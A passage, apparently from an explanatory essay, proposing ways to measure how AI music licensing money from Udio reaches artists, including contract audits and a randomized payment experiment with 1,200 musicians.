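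Udio or its partners could ask new subscribers for permission to check, through a survey or payment records, whether they drop a streaming service within a year. The three-in-seven calculation could then use an actual cancellation rate. To measure the split between labels and artists, an auditor could randomly sample contracts, trace each dollar of AI income to the artist's statement, and record how much went towards old debts.

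To measure how payments affect new work, researchers would need an experiment with payments large enough to change someone's plans. A collecting society could invite 1,200 working musicians and randomly assign 300 each to receive nothing extra, $100, $1,000 or $5,000 a year. The payments would cost about $1.8 million a year, or 5% of the $36 million pool in the earlier example. After two or three years, researchers could compare how many hours each group spent on music, how many musicians had left for other work, and how many new recordings they had finished. Counting registered songs would not be enough, because a musician can use an AI generator to make and register a thousand in a weekend. The researchers would also have to listen to a sample, ask for session files, and check whether other people were playing the recordings.
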